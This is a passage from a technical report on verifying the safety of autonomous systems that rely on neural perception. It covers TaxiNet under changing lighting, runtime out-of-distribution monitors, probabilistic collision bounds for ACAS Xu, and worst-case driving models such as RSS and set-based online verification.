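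Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the nearest image the generator can produce. The generator's recall is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of their nearest generated image. This measure detects mode collapse, a serious fault in GANs where the generator produces only a few kinds of image. One of their generators never produced the centre-line dashes. Such a generator makes the proof easier, because the network has fewer images to handle, but also less useful, because the proof doesn't cover the missing images.

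Recall could become part of the proof. If every real picture were within a distance r of a generated one, a verifier could check all pictures within r of the generated ones, which would include every real picture. Katz and colleagues left combining their method with pixel noise to future work. Even with that combination, a finite set of real pictures could only show how often the distance exceeds r, not that it never does.

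Geng and colleagues compare the controller's actions on the original and generated pictures, as well as the pictures themselves. In the braking test, the two commands differed by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With that test's brakes, this changes the deceleration by about 0.23 metres per second squared. If the difference always had the same sign, the car would be almost half a metre from its predicted position after two seconds. The researchers suggest a statistical bound on how far the real and modelled runs diverge, which would make the result a probabilistic claim.

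Akinwande and colleagues measure structural similarity, for which 1 means identical images. On held-out colour images, their world model scored 0.82 and the GAN 0.49. The grey GAN, which scored 0.45, resembles the scene least, and it is the only camera model for which they have a complete result, with no undecided cells.

In all three studies the "real" images come from simulators, so the measurements do not cover the difference between simulated and real camera images. Akinwande and colleagues point out that failures found in world models have also occurred in real systems. This is a good reason to search such models for failures, but it gives less support to a proof of safety, because a real camera may produce a dangerous image that the model never generates.

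### Why an attacker matters

Everything so far assumes that the camera's images come from the environment, but an attacker can choose them. An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered to make a network fail. The change is often too small for people to notice.

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of the 9,216 pixels in a 96 by 96 picture by +1 or −1, adds up the results and reports an obstacle if the total is positive. For one picture the total is 960. If every pixel randomly becomes one unit brighter or darker, the total typically changes by about 96, and the chance that it falls by 960 or more is less than one in 10²¹. An attacker who darkens every pixel with weight +1 by one unit and brightens every pixel with weight −1 by one unit lowers the total by 9,216, so changing each pixel in this way by little more than a tenth of a unit is enough to hide the obstacle.

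Three million random tests without an error would correctly bound the error rate on random inputs at about one in a million. The attack would still work every time, because the attacker deliberately picks an input that random sampling would almost never produce. In a closed loop, the attacker has many frames to disturb. Katz and colleagues cite earlier research, which found sequences of small disturbances that steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway.

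A worst-case certificate protects against such changes up to a limit. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the detector's total is at least 960 − 9,216ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.104. Verifiers calculate similar limits for real networks, and many VNN-COMP problems are of this type. The traffic-sign results show that a classifier can be accurate without being robust. The most accurate of the three classifiers recognised 96 per cent of German signs. The problems allowed each pixel to change by between 1 and 15 units. The winning tool found a successful attack in 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved any of them safe.

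For large networks, statistical certificates are easier to obtain than proofs. Two VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, include methods based on conformal prediction, whose guarantees are only probabilistic. Another, SobolBox, tests systematically chosen inputs for violations and can report that a property holds without proving it. It solved all 60 taxiing problems but gave two wrong answers on the 21 problems with road-image generators. A small chance of missing a bad input may be acceptable for random sensor noise, but an attacker will look for the inputs that the samples missed.

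Worst-case certificates have gaps too, because each one usually covers only small changes to one image, and a sticker or a bright light changes some pixels by far more than ε. A proof that uses a generator does not cover an attack either, because the attacker can use images the generator never produces. The TaxiNet monitor that allows for any report needs no limit on the attacker's changes to the image, but an attacker could still make it stop the aircraft at will.

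## Changed lighting and new places of use

Perception can also get worse without an attacker, when the light changes or the machine moves to another place. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of data collection and the conditions of use a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. Other causes of shift in the paper include blurred cameras, mountings that vibrate more as they wear, and a car designed for American roads and used in Britain.

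Lighting had a large effect on TaxiNet's accuracy. Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The earlier study pooled the images and reported 70 per cent, which doesn't describe the accuracy in either condition and depends on the proportion of bright images Boeing supplied (about 43 per cent, judging from the three percentages).

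The kinds of error also differ between bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network classified its state correctly in 964 bright images and as "centre, heading left" in 44. In the dark images, this error was more common than the correct classification, by 621 to 499. The error makes the controller turn the aircraft right.

A Markov chain built from the pooled table also resamples the lighting at every step, as if day could turn to night between one image and the next.

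### A separate table for each condition

Watson and colleagues build a table of error probabilities for each condition, in the same way as the pooled table. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, 20 for both bright and dark. They summarise each scenario by a matrix A and an error vector b. The entry A[s, s′] is the probability that a system starting in state s ends the scenario in state s′ without having failed, and b[s] is the probability that it fails during the scenario. If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the probability of failure is x·b.

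Two scenarios in succession have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part adds the chance of failing in the first scenario to the chance of surviving it and failing in the second.

The cart from the start of this report can serve as an example, with scenarios of one step. It drifts from the centre to the edge with probability 0.10, and at the edge the network makes the fatal error with probability 0.01 by day and 0.05 at dusk. With the states in the order centre, edge, the summaries are:

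| | A, from the centre | A, from the edge | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.99, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| dusk | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.95, 0 | 0, 0.05 |

If day comes first, a cart that starts in the centre fails within two steps with probability 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. If dusk comes first, the probability is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. The order matters because the cart can fail only in the second step.

For the taxiing aircraft, Watson and colleagues computed the chance of failure over two scenarios, or 40 steps. Each column below gives the result when the aircraft starts in a particular region with probability at least 0.9, assuming the worst case for the remaining probability.

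| Sequence | Centre, straight | Centre or near it | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

With a good start, the pooled table overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. An operator who saw only the pooled figure might ground an aircraft that could taxi by day, or let it taxi at night despite the higher risk.

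Computing the summaries took about 80 seconds, and after that any sequence takes almost no extra time. But splitting the images leaves fewer for each table, and Watson and colleagues use the resulting error rates without confidence intervals.

### A bound for any order and any length

Nobody can list in advance every order in which light and dark might follow each other. The researchers' acceleration rules avoid the need to. Suppose engineers find a condition φ on the starting probabilities and a number ε with two properties, whichever scenario comes next:

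- a system that starts within φ fails during the scenario with probability at most ε;
- if it does not fail, its new probabilities are again within φ.

Every scenario then starts within φ, and the system survives each one with probability at least 1 − ε. After k scenarios in any order, the chance of failure is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For the cart, φ can be "the chance of being at the edge is at most 10 per cent". The chance stays within that limit because a surviving cart is at the edge only if it has just drifted there from the centre. A step then fails with probability at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, by day or at dusk. The bound for 100 steps is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the true worst case, which is dusk at every step. Without φ, the engineers would have to assume the cart was at the edge at every step, so ε would be 0.05 and the bound would be 99.4 per cent.

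Watson and colleagues find φ by trial. They guess an ε, let φ be the set of starts from which every listed scenario fails with probability at most ε, and ask a solver whether the second property holds. If it does not, they raise ε. (Their own two-state illustration contains a slip. It gives ε as 0.15, but a permitted start with 70 per cent of the probability in the first state fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.)

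In bright light alone, TaxiNet satisfies the rule with ε = 0.01, so the risk over ten scenarios is at most 9.6 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark, the researchers report ε = 0.306, which raises the bound on the risk to 52 per cent after two scenarios and 97 per cent after ten. They say that the bounds are not tight and that readers should take the high figures "with a grain of salt", because the models are coarse.

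The second system is a simulated F1Tenth racing car that steers by laser distance measurements. Its "conditions" are stretches of track (left turns, right turns and straights), each lasting up to 30 steps. From a good start, the car fails with probability at most 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. The bound for a right turn, two straights and a left turn is 0.514, which is worse than for four left turns, so the state in which the car leaves one stretch affects the next. For tracks of any layout, the bound uses ε = 0.74 and is nearly useless. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13, and on straights alone it is 0 for a track of any length. A designer could therefore restrict the car to tracks without left turns until it handles them better.

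### Conditions missing from the list

The method needs an expert who can name every condition and supply data for each. It also assumes that conditions change abruptly, at the end of a scenario, and that the racing car's controller always has correct information about which kind of track it is on. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work.

The list is the weakest of these assumptions. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues tested an earlier version of TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated runs, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

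Some causes were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning. But the aircraft, which did very well at noon, also did badly between two and three in the afternoon under a clear sky, when the pictures were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

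An expert who listed the conditions as "bright" and "dark" would have put noon and the shadowed afternoon in the same table. The effect of clouds also depended on the hour. The aircraft performed much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at eight in the morning, but better under dark clouds at two in the afternoon. A list would therefore need combinations of conditions, each with its own images.

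Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82 per cent and removed the dependence on time of day and cloud cover. It did not fix a failure about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Because this failure depends on location, a list of weather conditions would not include it.

### Measuring fit in the new place

Peper and colleagues build an interval model from data in one environment, verify it, and then collect new data where the machine will operate to check whether the model still fits. α is the chance that the original data gave a false model, β bounds the probability of failure in any environment that the model contains, and γ bounds the probability that the model does not contain the new environment.

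Combining these results, the engineers may believe with probability 1 − γ that the chance of a safe run in the new place is at least 1 − β. α does not appear in this claim because the safety bound holds in the new environment if the model contains that environment, whether or not it contained the old one. But α still affects the result. A smaller α widens the intervals, so the model contains more new environments and the verified lower bound on the chance of a safe run falls.

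To compute the fit, the researchers start with a uniform prior over all possible sets of error probabilities in each state. Adding the new counts gives a Dirichlet distribution. They then draw random samples from it and count how many fall inside the model's intervals.

The arithmetic is simple when there are only two possible reports. The engineers saw two errors in 200 images of the cart at the edge, which gave an interval of 0.0012 to 0.036 for the error rate. If they take 200 images on a new track, two errors would give a fit of 97 per cent, eight would give about 30 per cent, and 20 would give practically zero.

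A poor fit means that the new place is different, but it may be safer. For example, if the network made no errors in 3,000 images on the new track, the fit would be only about 3 per cent, because the true error rate would almost certainly lie below the interval.

#### The waypoint and mountain-car tests

In the waypoint test, an agent crosses a square 12 units wide and must come within 2 units of its goal without hitting a barrier. The test has no camera and uses random noise in place of perception. The fits given earlier perfectly separate the four unshifted environments from the ten shifted ones.

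The ten shifts were easy to detect, however, because the agent succeeded in only 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs. The researchers counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly outside the model's range of 58 to 100 per cent. They left out milder shifts because they could not label them either way. The test therefore shows that the method detects a collapse in the success rate, but not how soon it would detect a decline.

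A fixed threshold may not work across models either. Peper and colleagues suggest that 0.5 would separate the two groups. But when they varied the size of the model's grid cells, the fit was between 0.31 and 0.46, apparently for unshifted data, so the same threshold would have rejected a familiar environment.

The mountain car estimates its position from noisy pictures. When it starts at or near top speed and already close to the summit, the model gives it at least a 0.9991 chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps. The researchers measured the model's fit only on 50 new runs with the original level of noise. They also show noisier pictures and larger errors in the estimated position, but report no fit for them, so it is unknown whether the method detects a shift in real pictures.

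The claim also requires the model to fit in every state at once, but the reported fit is a median over states. The researchers rejected the minimum because states with little data lower it. Even the minimum would overstate the probability that the model fits everywhere. The waypoint model has 576 states, and because the method treats them separately, a fit of 0.99 in each would give a probability of only 0.3 per cent that all of them fit. The median fit is useful as a warning, but it is not the 1 − γ of the theorem.

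#### Listing conditions or measuring fit

Watson's method gives an answer before the machine moves and covers changes of condition during a run, as long as each condition is on the list. Peper and colleagues' method can reveal a condition nobody anticipated, but only if it occurs while engineers are collecting data. The engineers also need the true state behind each new picture, which requires surveying equipment or a second positioning system at every new site. The result describes the site only as it was during data collection. Engineers could combine the two methods by building an interval table for each listed condition and checking how well each table fits at a new site.

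### Recognising unfamiliar pictures during operation

Because conditions can change after validation, the machine has to be checked while it is running. Hodge and colleagues write that these checks must catch both sudden changes, like a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, like plants growing around a farm robot.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is within the approved approach path. The second compares each picture's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of visual complexity) with those of the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the network. The table below shows the results on 2,212 simulated pictures of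 79 new runways. The first two columns are shares of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good results rejected | Error rate on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| approach path | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| unfamiliar pictures | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| all three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

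Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all pictures to do it, and the pictures they let through were almost as error-prone as before. The monitor for unfamiliar pictures did barely better than rejecting pictures at random. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use.

They then altered the pictures. With the strongest added brightness, the network was wrong 60.5 per cent of the time, and the second monitor rejected every picture. With a medium frosted blur, the network's error rate was 38.6 per cent, nearly double the original rate, yet the monitor rejected 19.4 per cent of pictures, almost the same share as without the blur. With the thickest fog, the monitor rejected 95 per cent of pictures, although the network was still right on 71 per cent.

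These results fit a warning from Hodge and colleagues that unfamiliar conditions are not necessarily unsafe. Their example is a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should work just as well under black ones. A network also fails on images much like those it learned from, so similarity to the training data does not guarantee safety.

Better monitors will not remove the problem entirely. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that detection cannot be perfect when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and shows that it may be unlearnable even without overlap.

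A detector can also be trained to recognise danger instead of novelty. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) simulated TaxiNet in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They estimated the states from which the aircraft would leave the runway in these conditions, and trained a detector on the images its camera would capture on the way. When the detector recognises such an image, a fallback controller takes over. They report that this works better than detectors based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee on the share of failures caught, but the guarantee is based on data from these six conditions and can fail in others.

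### Whether worst-case models avoid the problem

A worst-case claim does not depend on how often the conditions in its set E occur, but it does not cover conditions outside E. Engineers choose E from what they have seen or thought of, so they could have left the aircraft's shadow out of a worst-case set as easily as out of a probability table.

One practical advantage of the worst-case model is that its proof gives an explicit condition to check in a new place. The one-dimensional car stays in its lane if its perception error never exceeds 0.8 metres. If the largest error rises from 0.6 metres by day to 0.7 at night, the proof still applies without recalculation, whereas a failure probability computed from daytime error rates would be out of date. But the engineers know the night-time errors only from a sample, so they cannot be sure that the error will stay within 0.8 metres the next night.

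The enlarged conformal bounds described earlier instead take the worst case over distributions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) uses the added margin to cover the error of a generative model of the environment. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) states the usual assumption behind such margins, that the new distribution lies within a chosen distance of the old one. Under one common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an environment that produces errors the old one never could is infinitely far away, so no finite margin covers it.

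The TaxiNet model that allows any report in any state still covers the perception system's behavior under new lighting or at a new airport, because it already includes every possible report. It also relies on a motion model, however, which would be wrong on an icy taxiway.

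## Models of other aircraft and other cars

Even with perfect perception, a machine can be unsafe if other aircraft or cars move in ways its designers did not allow for. The environment model has to describe these movements too, and engineers again choose between assigning probabilities and assuming a worst case. A study of aircraft collision avoidance assigned probabilities to the movements, while a safety model for self-driving cars sets limits on them.

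### Worst-case advice and probable motion

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of approaching aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. They choose this advice from a large numeric table. A neural network can imitate the table in about a thousandth of the storage, but engineers have to show that the network's advice is safe. Earlier work proved properties of single pieces of advice. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) gives the example "always descend if the other aircraft is above and both are in level flight", and contrasts it with the requirement that matters, that the aircraft do not collide.

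*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) addresses that second requirement by bounding the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Its networks imitate an open-source system loosely based on ACAS X. They take four numbers as input, rather than images: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time τ until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. The analysis treats these inputs as exact. Once a second, a network chooses one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

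The construction has three steps:

1. Bound the advice. The researchers divide the inputs into cells, and a neural network verifier finds every advisory the network could give anywhere in a cell. If there is more than one, the algorithm splits the cell, down to a minimum size. Small cells therefore collect along the boundaries between advisories.
2. Give the motion probabilities. Each second, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at an eighth of g (the acceleration of gravity) or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The pilot who receives the advice responds a second late. After an instruction to climb, this pilot's aircraft usually accelerates upwards at g/3 or g/2, but with probability 0.2 it accelerates downwards.
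3. Work backwards from τ = 0. Cells in the collision region have probability 1. For every other cell c,

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ(c, a) of P(c′).

Here A(c) is the set of possible advisories, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ(c, a) contains every cell the aircraft could then enter.

Suppose an advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cell each can lead to has a collision probability of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, respectively. The advisory's score is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.033. If the network could also give a second advisory with a score of 0.05, the whole cell gets 0.05, even if the network gives that advisory only in one corner of the cell.

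The network and the aircraft's motion get different treatment because engineers know different things about them. The network is a fixed function, so a verifier can bound its advice without any data. Nobody knows how often aircraft occupy each part of a cell, so assuming the worst advisory is the safe choice. The motion has no comparably tight bound. Katz and colleagues point out that earlier worst-case studies could rule out collisions only under strong assumptions about how the aircraft move. Without those assumptions, some sequence of accelerations probably ends in a collision, and a worst-case analysis finds the system unsafe however unlikely that sequence is. In their own model, for instance, a pilot could move against 40 instructions in a row, with a probability of about 10⁻²⁸.

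### The collision probabilities

The first test used a simpler version in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. The bounds below apply 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Cells | Computing time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

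The networks are the same in every row. The first bound is useless because the calculation uses the worst reachable cell at every step, and this pessimism accumulates over 40 steps. Most of the improvement came from splitting cells whose possible next cells had very different collision probabilities.

The full version took about ten days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft are in level flight 40 seconds before losing horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0473. The highest bound for any starting state is 0.0605, which applies when both aircraft are descending fast and the other one is about 660 feet below. Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each starting point they tested. The collision probabilities estimated from these simulations were close to the bounds but did not exceed them.

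The risk of one in 20 is per encounter, not per flight, and every encounter in the model brings the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally. The other pilot does nothing to avoid a collision, and the pilot who receives the advice often moves the wrong way. Katz and colleagues call this response model conservative.

Other parts of the motion model may be too optimistic. The other aircraft's acceleration is a new random draw every second, which makes steady manoeuvres rare. An aircraft descending at 60 feet per second needs about 15 seconds to level off at g/8. Under the model, 15 identical draws in a row have a probability of 1 in 14 million, but real aircraft level off routinely. The bound is rigorous for the modelled traffic, but nobody has shown that it holds for traffic in which such manoeuvres are common.

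### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, used limits on other road users' behaviour instead of probabilities. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided that other road users stay within reasonable limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

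The simplest case is one car following another in the same lane. The smallest safe distance between them is

d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) },

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a_accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car must then apply;
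- b_max is the hardest braking assumed of the front car.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops. The last is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4. If the front car brakes at no more than 8, then

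d_min = 10 + 0.375 + 21.5²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

If the front car can brake at only 4 m/s², its stopping distance doubles to 50 metres and the safe distance falls to 18.2 metres. The table gives the results for other braking limits. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest front braking (m/s²) | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
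|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2 m | 0.9 s | 3,110 |
| 6 | 34.8 m | 1.7 s | 1,810 |
| 8 | 43.2 m | 2.2 s | 1,500 |
| unlimited | 68.2 m | 3.4 s | 980 |

The safety proof is by induction. As long as the distance is safe, the rear car may drive as it likes. When the distance stops being safe, it must respond within ρ and then brake at b_min or harder, and the formula guarantees that it has enough room. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this part of RSS with a theorem prover and also proves that the model is optimal in the direction of travel.

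Somebody has to choose the "worst case" in this proof, which is a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. Suppose a car keeps 18.2 metres behind another because its designers assumed a limit of 4 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at 8. If the rear car uses all the freedom the rules allow, it hits the front car after about 2.3 seconds, still travelling at about 14 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit covers more drivers but makes the car more defensive, and that with no limit the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values.

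### Predicting every lawful movement

The following-distance formula covers one kind of situation. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed a more general method, which computes during the drive where every other road user could be over the next few seconds. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls the goal legal safety, which means that the car must never cause an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

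If a car is at position p₀ with velocity v₀ and can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after t seconds it is somewhere in a disc with

centre p₀ + v₀t and radius ½at².

With an acceleration limit of 8 metres per second squared, the radius is 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) shrinks this set by intersecting it with others, such as the positions a car can reach without leaving the road, reversing or exceeding the speed limit by more than 20 per cent. Each set contains every permitted movement, so their intersection does too. The software also adds a "phantom" road user wherever a hidden one could emerge into the camera's view. The method assumes that perception detects every visible road user, so it computes no set for a pedestrian the detector misses.

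*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, uses these sets to check a car's plans. Any planner may propose a route. The software keeps the route up to the last moment when the car could still escape, then tries to add an escape manoeuvre. This manoeuvre must avoid all the sets and end in a lasting safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place. If the software finds one, the car may proceed; otherwise, the car carries out the escape manoeuvre from the previous check, which is still safe.

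This was tested in 127 experiments with a BMW. In one, a deliberately malicious planner steered at random and ignored a dummy car in the lane. In others, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, or a dummy represented a pedestrian crossing without looking. The BMW avoided a collision every time.

They also recorded four human-driven trips in afternoon traffic near Munich and afterwards checked the driver's movements. On the drive with the most interventions, the software verified 98.36 per cent of 6,157 situations. Of the 101 failures, 47 were justified, including 26 in which the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 of them because the software lacked right-of-way rules and expected oncoming cars to turn across the BMW's path. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

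Pek and Althoff conclude that the method is not overly conservative, but this result depends on the acceleration limits assumed for other cars. Their parameters allow up to 5 metres per second squared, whereas Koschi and Althoff use 8 by default. After three seconds, the set of positions a car could reach has a radius of 22.5 metres with the lower limit and 36 metres with the higher one. Larger sets would probably have caused more failed checks.

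Koschi and Althoff also counted how often road users on the same drives broke the assumed limits. Cars exceeded the acceleration limit in 0.03 per cent of cases, and pedestrians exceeded their limit of 2 metres per second in 5.83 per cent. Most violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, but some were real. In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, the predicted sets had always contained the true path.

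When someone exceeds a limit, the software raises it to just above the measured value. For pedestrians, the average new speed limit was 3.39 metres per second. Later plans use the new limit, but the current escape manoeuvre still relies on the old one. In 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian running at 3.4 metres per second gets about 2 metres further than one who keeps to the old limit.

### Planning with probabilities

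A probabilistic planner predicts how likely each movement is and searches for a route with an acceptable risk. Koschi and Althoff list many prediction methods, including neural networks that forecast the most likely paths of cars or pedestrians and grids that give the probability that each patch of road is occupied. Some planners use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decisions under incomplete information, to reduce the risk from hidden road users.

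Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Under the model, the chance of a collision is 2 per cent if the car passes at 14 metres per second, 0.5 per cent at 10 and zero at 6. With a risk limit of 1 per cent, a probabilistic planner passes at 10. A worst-case planner that assumes the pedestrian may step out at any moment, however unlikely that is, passes at 6. The probabilistic planner therefore gets through traffic faster, and it can respond to evidence such as whether the pedestrian is looking at the car.

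A limit of 1 per cent would be unacceptable on real roads, because a car with a 0.5 per cent chance of a collision per encounter would meet it and still hit about five pedestrians in every 1,000 such encounters. A realistic limit has to be far lower, so the plan then depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate. By the 3/n rule, showing that pedestrians make a certain movement less than once in a million encounters would take about three million encounters in which no pedestrian made it.

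The designers of the DeepDECS robot planned in this way, although they permitted a 10 per cent risk of collision per journey, which would be far too high for a public road. They could not have traded safety against journey time with a worst-case analysis, because it treats every controller that permits a collision as equally unsafe.

### The case against each

The main objection to worst-case models is that they can leave the car with no permitted movement. Pek and Althoff acknowledge that the predicted sets may grow quickly and rule out every plan. They therefore verify only the next short stretch and an escape from it, which lets the car keep moving in most situations.

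*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentler braking in the escape manoeuvre takes longer, so the prediction has to reach further ahead and the sets become larger. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 2.5 seconds if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and in 5 seconds if it brakes at 4. Doubling the time quadruples the radius of the disc. The paper uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between comfort and progress.

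Hidden road users make the problem worse. According to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), RSS may require speeds below 10 kilometres per hour near places where a pedestrian could be hidden. A car can be less cautious if it uses its earlier observations. If a side road was empty for 30 metres one second ago and cars there travel at 14 metres per second or less, a hidden car must still be at least 16 metres away. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses this kind of reasoning so that the car can drive more efficiently while keeping the safety guarantee.

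Critics of probabilistic models point out that the data come from people who react to the vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts a car's accident rate to within one in a billion. Engineers then change the car's driving policy, and once in 100 million times the new policy does something odd that confuses other drivers. The simulator may not reproduce this confusion, because the old policy never caused it. The same problem affects test drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would require starting again.

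Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, add that a collision probability does not prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. Koschi and Althoff consider most probabilistic methods to offer no guarantee, and a guarantee under legal assumptions to be better than none. Their claim about probabilistic methods is too broad if it includes work like the collision-avoidance study, which proves a bound on a probability under stated assumptions.

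Worst-case models also rely partly on other people responding properly. A car designed on the assumption that nobody would ever make room could not change lanes in dense traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption as useless. Koschi and Althoff assume that drivers behind the car, or merging in front of it, keep a safe distance. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because people may not follow its common-sense rules, but their own method relies on traffic laws, which people also break. Physical limits, such as tyre grip, hold however people react, but limits set by custom may change once people get used to driving among automated cars.

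A car can also use both kinds of prediction. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff describe probabilistic models as useful for long-term planning and use sets to verify the plans. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model chooses the car's manoeuvres. The system uses the most likely paths of other vehicles to rule out manoeuvres that would break traffic rules, and sets to determine where the car must not go. A poor probabilistic forecast may then make the car hesitate or the ride uncomfortable, but it does not cause a collision as long as other vehicles stay within the sets.

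### How the limits are set

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846. IEEE (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do in common driving scenarios, which developers must consider in safety-related models for automated driving. The stated goal in IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) is to help vehicles drive safely without restricting them unnecessarily. The assumptions cover the motion of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, such as their speed and acceleration.

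Developers still need numerical values, and a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding them for a particular situation, updating them as the situation develops, and validating the choice. IEEE (2024) recommends testing the values by comparing the safety model's output with the developer's own performance goals, so those goals influence which values count as reasonable. IEEE's working group has also completed 2846a-2025, an amendment to the main standard, which is listed on the group's page as pending publication. The group warns that neither the standard nor the guidance guarantees the safety of the whole system, and the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction.

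Researchers usually take the numbers for these models from recorded traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites a study that chose RSS distances using HighD, a dataset of motorway traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits for four IEEE 2846 scenarios so that each has a measurable rate of occurrence, which lets readers inspect the choice. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* criticizes RSS because the assumptions behind its criteria and the method of assessing the remaining risk are undisclosed.

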